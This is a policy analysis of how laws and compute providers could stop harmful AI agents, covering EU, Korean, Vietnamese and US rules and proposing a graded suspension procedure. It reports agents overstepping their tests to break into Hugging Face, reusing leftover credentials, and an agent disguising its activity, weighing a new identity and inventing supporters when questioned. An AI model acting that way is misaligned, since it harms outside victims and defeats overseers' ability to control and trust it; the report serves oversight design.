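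Agents may move too fast for abuse desks' timetables. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, about half the time AWS gives a customer to answer an abuse report.

Bots are also fast, but they mostly repeat what their controller has ordered, while an agent can try something else when one approach fails. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions, and although most failed, the rest were enough for the hack to succeed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

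An agent operator's intentions are harder to judge than those of an infected computer's owner, who is almost always a victim. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic started their agents on purpose but did not want them to attack outsiders. OpenAI's agents still looked like a deliberate attacker to Hugging Face. The operator's intentions affect whether a notice helps. An operator that did not intend the harm will usually want to stop it and may be able to do so faster than anyone else; AISI did so in an hour. A notice to a malicious operator would mainly give it time to move elsewhere.

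An agent is also less tied to one machine. An infected camera can do no more harm once its owner unplugs it. OpenAI, by contrast, disabled the benchmark on 20 July and had shut down the workloads using the main model's family by 23 July, but then found another version of the model, which it shut down on 29 July. Other agents can also use what an agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had created. A provider that stops an agent may therefore also have to revoke the agent's credentials and close its accounts elsewhere, which the provider often cannot do alone.

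Botnet controllers often find ways around a disruption, but an agent may do so itself. When people publicly questioned the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Suspending its GitHub account might only have prompted it to open another. This evidence is limited because the agent was reacting to suspicion, not to a shutdown. When AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines, the activity stopped.

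Suspending an account also stops the lawful work running on it. A walled garden usually interrupts only one household or small business, but a compute customer may run many agents on one account, along with services that its own customers depend on, as Railway did. AISI could accept ending every run because it lost only test results. Only ten of its 122 runs had involved unauthorised actions, so a provider that suspended a commercial account with the same mix would interrupt about eleven harmless jobs for each harmful one. Stopping only the harmful job would be fairer to the customer, but the provider often cannot tell from traffic records which job that is.

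## Laws and proposals that would oblige providers to stop an agent

As of December 2026, compute providers mostly decide for themselves whether to suspend a customer's harmful agent. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that none in force covers the servers on which agents run. Older laws on hosting and exports apply to the companies that own those servers, but lawmakers wrote them to deal with illegal content and restricted chips.

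### Hosting immunity in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosting companies, including cloud companies, from liability for information that customers store with them. A host loses this protection if it learns of illegal activity or content and does not act quickly to remove the content or disable access to it.

The rule gives hosts an incentive to act but does not require them to. A host that ignores a well-documented report can lose its protection from liability, but the victim must still show that some other law makes the host liable.

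It is also unclear how well the rule fits a running agent. Malware or stolen passwords on a rented server would probably count as illegal content. But most of the harm comes from what the agent does, and the same program may be lawful when its operator uses it on their own systems. The Act's test of what the host knows covers both "illegal activity" and "illegal content", but the response it requires is to remove or disable access to the content.

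Under a broad reading of the immunity, a host that switches off the server has disabled access to the content behind the attack and so remains immune. Under a narrow reading, the immunity covers only stored information and would not protect the host from claims about an agent's attacks. The host would then have more reason to act, but only if national law made it liable.

The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store or send. An EU duty to stop harmful agents would therefore fit existing law best if it took effect when someone outside the host reported an agent. Relying on such reports may not make harmful agents much harder to detect, since in the Hugging Face intrusion each host seems to have held only a small part of the evidence.

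### The AI Act's stop button

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The "provider" must build this control. In the Act, that term means the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, not the compute provider. The "deployer", roughly the operator, must suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities. A company that only rents out the server has no part in the procedure, and Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button.

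Many agents fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and listed uses such as education and the administration of justice, so an agent that writes or tests software would often not qualify. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

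The European Commission can separately require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Such an order could stop agents that call a hosted model, though lawful users might lose access too. It would do little to stop agents that run on an open model their operators have already downloaded.

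The Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which range from two to fifteen days, are also long compared with how fast agents can act. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours.

### Where officials can order a stop

A 2020 article of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless they have good cause not to.

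The power applies only in narrow circumstances, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because it threatened data rather than lives. Officials might also order a shutdown that a company cannot carry out, since the science ministry can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function. The article does not mention servers, so it is unclear whether a company that only rents them out would count as a provider.

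Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not fill these gaps. It lets the science minister order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision for funding research into how to implement it, which suggests the 2020 power is not yet ready for use.

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, temporarily suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The responsible agencies can also require a suspension. Perez considers this division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law in the survey.

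### What the survey of forty instruments counted

Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement. Perez defines this as a rule that lets officials order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the system to include a means of stopping it. The seven are the EU AI Act, the two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act.

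Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four deal with a service or someone's use of it. For example, California's law requires an AI company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer disclose where its output came from.

None of the seven laws and proposals gives complete rules on how companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may restart. The EU AI Act requires a "safe state" without defining one. China's 2026 rules on humanlike chatbots partly cover preservation by requiring a company that stops a service over a major security threat to store the records.

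The survey leaves out some rules that are closer to a compute provider's suspension of a customer than the ones it counts. A Chinese technical document from 2024 provides for suspending a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Perez did not count such measures because the AI system keeps running for everyone else. But a compute provider would normally want to stop one customer without interrupting the others.

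Perez also limited the survey to instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, which excludes general powers over infrastructure such as Germany's power to make ISPs redirect malicious traffic. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI law contains little about stopping agents, but weaker evidence that governments have no power over servers.

### American rules on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), they would also have to report any transaction with those customers that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that companies would have to report transactions they knew met this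 description and those they realised were highly likely to.

The Commerce Department does not seem to have finalized the proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025, and there is no sign of progress since. The government has also revoked one of the two executive orders it relied on. Neither of the proposal's main duties would have required a cloud company to stop an agent. The reporting duty concerned training, so an operator who rented chips to run a finished open model would not have triggered it.

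Export controls on AI chips have since created some duties to check customers. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January requires applicants for some export licences to show that the recipient of the chips will screen its own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users based in China, Russia or six other places, and those whose parent company is based there.

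A further rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around chip export limits by renting the chips in third countries.

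These rules could lead a data centre to turn away a customer because of where its parent company is based, but not because of what the customer's agents do. An American or Dutch company's agent could attack strangers without breaching the rules. But the rules give data centres a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which would help anyone trying to trace an agent's operator.

American AI laws concentrate on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Perez notes that neither law gives that office the power to interrupt the model. California is also testing general law in a suit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged attacks, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*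 (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

### The June directive

The US government used export law to bring about the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employed.

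The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but did not publish the directive or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in statute.

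Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the bypass, and restored access in stages.

The order named only foreign nationals, yet American customers also lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Compute providers could easily face the same difficulty in limiting a shutdown to its targets. If a government told a provider to stop every agent built on a particular open model, the provider usually could not tell which customers were running that model. If the order concerned one agent on an account with dozens, the provider might have to suspend the whole account. Providers should build a way to separate customers or jobs before such an order arrives.

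The episode is less useful as a guide to how a government should handle an attack in progress. Nobody had shown that either model was harming anyone, so it was hard to justify cutting off so many people. A provider would have a much better case for suspending a whole account if that were the only way to stop an agent from breaking into a hospital.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill now before Congress would require large AI companies to prepare for narrower stops. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a covered company would have to be able to do four things:

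- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, including any of these steps. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from monitoring, the pursuit of goals that nobody intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

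The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit or inspection. Few of the laws in Perez's survey are this detailed.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the June directive, which the sponsors call an awkward use of export law, and to the Hugging Face intrusion. However, the bill might not have covered the intrusion, because it excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The sponsor's text is dated 13 July,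 eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

The bill would also not cover most compute providers. It applies to companies that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A cloud company that sells access to a leading model could qualify. A company that rents chips to an operator running an open model would not, because it does not offer the model to anyone. Yet when an operator runs an open model on rented chips, the compute provider is usually the only company that can both identify the operator and stop the agent.

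Perez reported in October that the bill was with a House subcommittee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came closer to a duty on compute providers in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

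The bill had separate rules for companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill covered, the company would have had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep records of access. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

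Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Even if he had signed it, the threshold would have excluded someone who rented a few chips to run an agent. The bill required cluster operators to be able to stop a customer but did not specify when they should do so.

### Emergency orders to infrastructure companies

Perez proposes letting the agency that oversees an AI system issue emergency orders to the companies that control the infrastructure. The proposal differs from the AI Kill Switch Act in who receives an order and how the order ends.

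| | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Large companies that offer powerful AI systems to others | Compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect agents to their tools |
| When officials can issue it | After a covered incident | When necessary to avert serious, imminent harm |
| What it stops | Anything from one account to the whole system, in proportion to the incident | Specified agent activity, with as little disruption to other users as possible |
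| How long it lasts | No limit | A short period, renewable only if officials show again that it is necessary |
| How the system restarts | No conditions | The order states the conditions and who can certify that the company has met them |
| How the recipient can object | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days, then a federal court; the order stays in force meanwhile | Prompt review |

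Perez's version suits agents better because officials could act before the harm happened, and the order could reach the only company able to stop an open model on rented chips. But "serious, imminent harm" would be hard to judge from traffic records, so an agency would probably need evidence from the victim or the operator first.

Stopping an agent may require several companies to act together. Even if the model's developer refuses further calls, for example, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Perez would therefore require a binding plan, agreed before the agent goes into use, among all the companies whose help would be needed to stop it. Companies would also have to check that a stop order was genuine, since a criminal could forge one to shut down a competitor or a hospital.

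Perez uses Conficker to argue against relying on goodwill. A participant in the group that contained the worm recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The example only partly supports the argument, because the volunteers did cut the worm off from its controllers, though the infected machines took years to disappear. Voluntary cooperation may therefore be enough in an emergency that engages every company's experts, but less reliable for routinely acting on reports.

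Legal authority to stop an agent is useful only if somebody can carry out the order. Perez's incident data provide little evidence on whether this is possible for an agent on a rented server, which the compute provider can at least switch off. In 35 incidents involving autonomous systems, a stop was possible but absent, and the missing element was technical in 30 of them. However, most of those 30 involved vehicles (15) or robots (8), and only six involved software agents.

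### The case for compute providers as intermediaries

Scholars who argued for regulating compute providers first focused on the training of large models. Ansari credits Janet Egan and Lennart Heim with proposing bank-style identity checks on customers who develop advanced AI. Heim and other co-authors then widened the argument by describing four roles for compute providers: securing AI systems, keeping records for regulators, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules by cutting customers off.

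Providers can extend record-keeping and enforcement from training to agents fairly easily, because they already keep account records and can switch off servers. Verification is harder to extend, because a training run large enough to interest a regulator uses many chips for weeks, whereas a harmful agent may look much like a harmless one.

*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper for a law conference in Singapore, starts instead from the duties of states. Under international law, a state may have to take reasonable care that people do not use its territory to harm other states. The paper proposes that states meet this duty by regulating compute providers through customer identification, record-keeping, reports of defined high-risk activity and targeted suspensions. It does not claim that the duty binds private companies directly. The burden on a provider would depend on how severe and likely the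 harm is, and on the provider's knowledge, resources, control over the infrastructure and influence over the customer.

Under this test, a compute provider would be expected to do more once it receives a detailed report of misuse. In the Hugging Face intrusion, Modal controlled the servers and had influence over its customer, but it had little reason to know that an outsider was misusing the customer's application. A detailed report from Hugging Face would have given it that reason. This is an inference from the paper's criteria, which its abstract applies to influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance rather than to runaway agents.

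### Objections to a duty on providers

A duty to suspend would make private companies judge their customers' conduct without a court. If the law punished only slow action, a cautious provider would suspend innocent customers to protect itself. Google Cloud has already cut off its customer Railway by mistake. Hosts can also do too little. The Dutch host that police raided in 2020 mostly ignored complaints unless they threatened its own business.

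This is a better reason to design the duty carefully than to reject it, because providers already suspend customers under their own contracts. A public order with written reasons would at least make officials answer for the decision. Officials can be careless about this too, as the unpublished directive of June 2026 shows.

Another objection is confidentiality, since a duty to detect harmful agents could push providers to inspect customers' disks, memory or requests to a model. A duty to respond to reports avoids most of this inspection, but providers would miss harm that nobody has noticed.

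Operators could respond to a strict national law by renting servers elsewhere. The November chip rule covers data centres outside the United States through the chips they use, and the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market, but neither requires a foreign compute provider to stop a harmful agent. Perez discusses making AI chips that would keep working only if a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. That could constrain a host that refused to cooperate, but it would also give whoever controlled the renewals enormous power over lawful users.

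Open models are the hardest problem because some can run on an operator's own equipment. Ansari cites one author who thinks efficient open models have made control through large compute providers partly obsolete, and another who argues that restricting access to such models without controlling hardware only moves the risk. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic researchers warned in October 2026 that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

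The less computing power a harmful agent needs, the more this weakens a duty on compute providers. A single agent built on a small model may need only a desktop computer. An operation like July's, with about 1,200 agents running a leading model, would be hard to sustain without rented chips, although an attacker could divide the work among many small providers or use other people's hacked servers.

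## A suspension procedure for compute providers

No law yet specifies when compute providers should suspend a customer's harmful agent or how they should restore the customer's access. Providers could base a procedure on what ISPs learned about quarantine and on recent proposals for AI agents. Most of the ISP findings concern home customers with infected devices, so applying them to agents is an inference.

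| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | A victim or other reporter sends evidence in a standard form | Existing format for abuse reports; published proposals for agents |
| 2. Second check | The provider compares the report with a separate source | ISP evidence |
| 3. Identification | The provider finds the account and a person who can stop the agent | ISP practice for accounts; published proposals for agents |
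| 4. Restriction | The provider applies the mildest restriction that stops the harm | ISP evidence that restriction works; the grades are partly a published proposal and partly inference |
| 5. Notice | The provider tells the operator what it restricted and why | ISP evidence |
| 6. Repair | The operator fixes the cause and reverses the damage where possible | ISP practice for access; published proposals for reversal |
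| 7. Release | The provider lifts the restriction | ISP evidence, adapted by inference |
| 8. Appeal | Someone new reviews a disputed decision | Published proposals for government orders; inference for providers' own decisions |
| 9. Published figures | The provider reports speed, recurrence and mistakes | ISP evidence that such figures were missing; the choice of figures is inference |

### A report the provider can use

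Many abuse reports are too incomplete to act on, as the Dutch host Worldstream found. A standard form would help, such as the existing eXtended Abuse Reporting Format (XARF), which sets out how to describe each kind of abuse so that software can read the report. The security company Abusix developed XARF with other abuse reporters and network operators, and lists government response teams, large ISPs and large cloud hosts among the format's users. XARF moved to a new version in 2026, and its maintainers archived the old one in June.

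Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a separate alert standard that companies providing agent services would use to warn one another. A victim's report could be simpler, since the victim may not know that the attacker is an agent. It should include the usual times, addresses and logs, and state whether the activity is continuing, which credentials the attacker used and whether the attacker presented any identifier.

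*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) would go further and let agents file reports about other agents. It points out that when an agent runs on its owner's computer, reports from those who deal with it may be the only way to monitor it. It also warns that attackers could flood the system with false reports to distract from real ones. A provider could limit this by scoring reporters on their past accuracy, as the German ISP 1&1 did, as long as staff still read detailed reports from newcomers.

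### Why one alarm is rarely enough

Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 programs, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful programs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when harm is rare:

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Wrong alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

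The detector rarely misjudges a program, but harmless programs outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, so most of the programs it flags are harmless. If the provider suspended every flagged program, it would interrupt ten innocent customers for each harmful program it stopped.

A second check can solve most of this problem, but only if it can detect the harm and makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows what happens to the 1,099 alarms under several kinds of second check when the provider acts only if both checks agree.

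| Second check | Harmful programs confirmed | Harmless programs confirmed | Share right | Harmful programs missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 1 |
| Independent and equally accurate | 98 | 1 | 99% | 2 |
| Independent but weaker (catches 90%, wrongly flags 5%) | 89 | 50 | 64% | 11 |
| Catches 99%, but repeats a fifth of the first detector's mistakes | 98 | 200 | 33% | 2 |
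| Independent, but sees only 10% of harmful programs | 10 | 1 | 91% | 90 |

The fourth row could describe two detectors that both watch for large numbers of outgoing connections. Both would flag a security company scanning its clients' systems with permission. A victim's log would add more to the provider's traffic records than a second detector of this kind, because it can show what the connections did when they arrived.

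The last row resembles the Dutch ISPs' overcautious rule of acting only when two abuse feeds agreed. A provider should therefore investigate each alarm without waiting for a second feed to list the same program.

Starting from victims' reports also helps. Suppose one report in five is right, close to the share on which Worldstream acted. The odds that a report is right are then 1 to 4, compared with odds of about 1 to 10,000 that a program picked at random is harmful. The weaker check in the table is 18 times as likely to flag a harmful program as a harmless one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). It would raise the odds to 18 to 4, so 82% of the reports it confirmed would be right. A provider with mediocre detection could do fairly well by checking reports, although it would miss any harm that nobody reported.

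### Finding the person who can stop the agent

The provider can match an address and time to an account, much as an ISP does. But the account holder may not be the agent's operator. They may be a reseller, the victim of a hack, or someone who, like Modal's customer, left an application exposed.

If the agent calls a hosted model, the model's developer may be able to identify the operator. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find the right account among the developer's many users:

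1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts an unusual piece of text where the agent will read it. This could be an invented reference number in a support message.
2. The agent passes the text to its model as part of its next request.
3. The body sends the text and a narrow time window to the developer.
4. The developer searches its logs for the text and finds the account that sent it.

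The developer would accept only authenticated requests, limit their number and keep a record for auditors. In tests on agents whose operators were not trying to hide, the method found the right session almost every time. A malicious operator could rewrite incoming text to remove the marker, so in such cases Chocron and colleagues use features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a telephone call.

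The method works only if the developer keeps logs and the agent reads the planted text. It does not work for models that operators run themselves, which is where compute providers matter most. In those cases, the provider must work through its own customer. Livingood and colleagues gave similar advice for businesses where 500 people share one internet address, suggesting that the network administrator be sent the time, the infected machine's port number and the sites it had contacted. A reseller with the same details could find and stop one client's program without losing its whole account.

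Agent identifiers could make this search faster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry a persistent identifier that others can verify cryptographically. Blycha and colleagues would put agents on a register that ties each to a legally responsible person or organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an identifier should distinguish one running agent from identical copies of it. A provider that knows only the type of agent might have to stop every copy, which would be unfair. None of these identifiers would reliably expose a malicious operator, who could leave the identifier off or steal someone else's.

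### Four restrictions, from mild to severe

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would have officials consider graded measures for AI developers, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. Compute providers have different controls but could grade them the same way.

| Restriction | What it preserves | What it breaks for the customer | What it breaks for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit outgoing connections | The running program, its memory and files, and usually access for visitors | Calls to outside tools, models or payment services that the provider blocks | Features that need those calls |
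| Withdraw credentials | The running program and its network access | Everything that uses the same keys, including harmless programs | Services that log in with those keys |
| Pause, with a saved copy of memory and logs | The program's state at that moment, for repair and as evidence | All work on the machine; some jobs may fail when it resumes | The whole service, unless a backup takes over |
| Close the account | Only what the provider has saved separately | Every service on the account and eventually its data | Everything that depends on the account |

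The mildest version of the first restriction blocks traffic only to the victim who complained. If the report is wrong, an innocent customer loses almost nothing, so the provider can do this within minutes on fairly weak evidence. The provider should first confirm that the reporter controls the address to be blocked, or a competitor could use false reports to cut a company off from its suppliers. A stricter version permits connections only to a short list of addresses, as a strict walled garden does.

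Agents may find ways around either version. Perez observes that when an agent loses one tool, it may try again, use another tool or send the task by a different route. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents relayed traffic through other companies' services, so blocking direct connections to the victim might have achieved little.

Cancelling credentials stops an agent from using accounts it should not have, wherever it is running. But a provider can cancel only the keys it issued and has to ask other companies to cancel theirs. An agent that has copied several keys may keep working until all of them are cancelled.

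A pause is the strongest restriction the provider can fully reverse. The provider should first cut the network connection, then save the memory and logs, and only then stop the machine. Perez warns that simply cutting the power may destroy the records needed to reconstruct what happened. The saved copy may hold passwords and confidential data, so staff should open it only if the customer agrees or the law requires it.

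Once a provider has paused an agent, closing the operator's account adds little immediate protection. Closure makes sense mainly when the operator meant to cause harm or repeatedly refuses to prevent it. Neither step undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or making payments.

### Suspending without warning

The main argument for acting without warning is that an agent can do serious damage before the customer's deadline for answering an abuse report. A warning could also give a malicious operator time to move the agent, and an agent that reads the warning might hide its tracks. One agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test did this when people questioned it.

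The argument against restricting programs is that mistakes do damage, as when Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway. How much this matters depends on the evidence and the restriction. Let H be the average harm that a restriction prevents when the program is harmful, and W the average harm that a wrongful restriction causes. In the invented example, acting on the first detector alone does more good than harm only if 99 × H is greater than 1,000 × W, so H must be more than about ten times W. With an equally accurate, independent second check, H need only be more than about a hundredth of W.

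A provider should not pause a machine on a single automated alarm, except perhaps where the possible harm is extreme. It can reasonably pause one without warning when a second source confirms an ongoing attack. If nobody is in immediate danger, as with a vulnerable server that has not attacked anyone, the provider should warn the customer first, since an email alone was usually enough in the Delft study of abusable services.

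### A notice that the agent cannot intercept

An operator's agent may have access to the mailbox where the provider sends its notice, and could delete the notice before the operator sees it. ISPs faced a similar problem when someone had stolen a customer's email password. Livingood and colleagues recommend using more than one method of notice and agreeing on a preferred one when the customer signs up. Compute providers should ask operators for a telephone number or another channel that their agents cannot use.

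The notice should name the affected program, describe the evidence and explain what still works, how to make repairs and how to appeal. The law firm Alston & Bird advises in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) that ignoring earlier warnings could affect whether a court finds that an operator acted knowingly under US computer-crime law. Operators therefore have a reason to take even a mild notice seriously.

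### Repair and reversal

Operators need access to a paused machine to repair it. Hetzner's practice of allowing access from one approved address is a good model. Operators then have to find out why the agent caused harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a log of each agent's actions, intermediate results and messages to other agents, with enough context to reconstruct the failure. Operators who kept no such log may have only the provider's saved copy to examine.

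Before resuming that copy, the operator needs to change the instructions, permissions or tools that led to the harm, because otherwise the agent would go back to the same task. If an outsider has hacked the server, the safest repair is usually to wipe it and rebuild it from a clean backup, as Livingood and colleagues advise for badly infected computers.

Repair may also involve undoing what the agent did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", standard ways to void or reverse an agent's actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. A compute provider could restore its own customer's files to an earlier version, but payment companies, websites and others would have to reverse most effects. Rollbacks cannot undo physical injury or make a stolen secret private again. They could also make operators careless, since others would bear some of the harm from poor supervision.

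Perez would reduce the need to reverse actions by delaying when the most dangerous ones become final. A bank might hold an agent's transfer for a time, or a storage service might keep deleted files recoverable. Delays would also slow legitimate work, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

### Release, expiry and appeal

The ISP trials support self-release for a first offence but not for repeat cases. Compute providers could likewise let operators lift mild restrictions themselves after a first case of unintended harm, but the operator should confirm the repair through the separate channel used for the notice. Otherwise, the agent could fill in the release form itself, just as an agent in the AI Security Institute's test invented human supporters. After a confirmed break-in, the provider's staff should check what has changed before they restore full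 access.

Automatic expiry is harder to apply to AI agents than to ISP customers. Most customers who waited for the Delft ISP's 30-day quarantine limit to expire were clean afterwards, but a paused agent does not update or restart, so it would resume where it stopped. However, without a time limit, a provider could forget about an innocent customer and leave the restriction in place.

The deadline should apply to the provider's decision. If the provider restricts a program on unconfirmed evidence, the restriction should end after perhaps a day unless a second check supports it. The one-day limit is a judgement, and providers would need to test whether their staff could meet it. The provider could keep a confirmed restriction in place for longer, but staff should have to justify each extension. The provider should not delete the data while an appeal is open.

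Unlike a request for release, an appeal claims that the provider was wrong to suspend the customer, so the provider should not require repairs first. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal. When an AI company challenges a government order, the U.S. House of Representatives bill treats an official's silence as a refusal, which gives officials a reason to delay. If a provider does not answer an appeal of its own suspension in time, it should move the customer to a milder restriction, such as a limit on outgoing connections, unless that would let a confirmed attack resume.

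### Services that people depend on

Suddenly stopping a hospital's booking system or a payment service can harm many people, which is a strong reason to give such services special treatment, though only a weak one to exempt them from suspension. The business customers whom the Delft ISP exempted from quarantine had the longest Mirai infections, and an exempt hospital server could likewise keep attacking other hospitals.

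Customers that run critical services should register in advance, name a contact who is available at all hours, and keep those services separate from experimental agents. The provider would then try to restrict only the harmful program and call the contact before pausing anything else. The provider should verify each registration, because attackers would otherwise pose as critical customers such as hospitals.

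Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an AI-related interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly lists switching to a backup system or an earlier version among the measures officials should consider. Suspending a customer is much safer when it has a working backup, so the customer's preparation also protects the attack's victims. If no backup exists and the agent is attacking others, the provider has to weigh the harm of suspension against the harm of the attack, and no general rule can decide this in advance.

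### Repeat cases and copies elsewhere

Providers should keep a history of restrictions, as Livingood and colleagues recommend for infected customers. After a second case with the same cause within 30 days, operators should no longer be able to lift the restriction themselves, which was the rule for customers of the Delft ISP. After a third case, the provider could require a written plan and limit the agent's outgoing connections until the plan has worked for a while. It should close the account only if the operator refuses to act or intended the harm.

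A simple count of incidents would be unfair to large customers. Someone who runs 10,000 programs will have more incidents than someone who runs ten, even if each program is equally safe. Providers should therefore look at how often incidents occur per program and whether the incidents share a cause, especially when the customer is a reseller.

Suspending an agent at one provider does not stop a copy running at another. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes a shopping and media agent that malfunctions and starts to spam the services it uses. Each service can cancel the agent's access key or block its address, but the agent can move to new services. If the user does not respond to warnings, an identifier that several services recognise could provide a backup way to stop the agent.

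Providers would also need somewhere to share information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which model developers, cloud companies and others would pool signs of attacks by agents and coordinate their response. They argue that attackers already spread their work over several models and companies, so no single company sees enough of it. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this argument, even though nobody ordered the attack.

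Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If every provider copied one company's wrongful suspension, an innocent customer could lose all its services at once. Providers should share the evidence and any identifiers, and each should check its own records before acting. A provider that reverses a suspension should send the correction to everyone who received the original warning.

### Figures a provider should publish

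A lack of data hampered reviewers of the Australian icode. Compute providers could avoid this problem by publishing a small set of figures, with the number of cases behind each percentage.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Reports | Number received, share confirmed and share leading to a restriction, by type of reporter |
| Time to action | Time from a usable report to the restriction that stopped the harm: the median and the slowest 10% |
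| Recurrence | Share of released cases in which the same harm returns within 30 days, separately for self-release and staff release |
| Wrongful suspensions | Share of suspensions that an appeal or audit found mistaken |
| Time to restore | Time from a wrongful suspension to full service |
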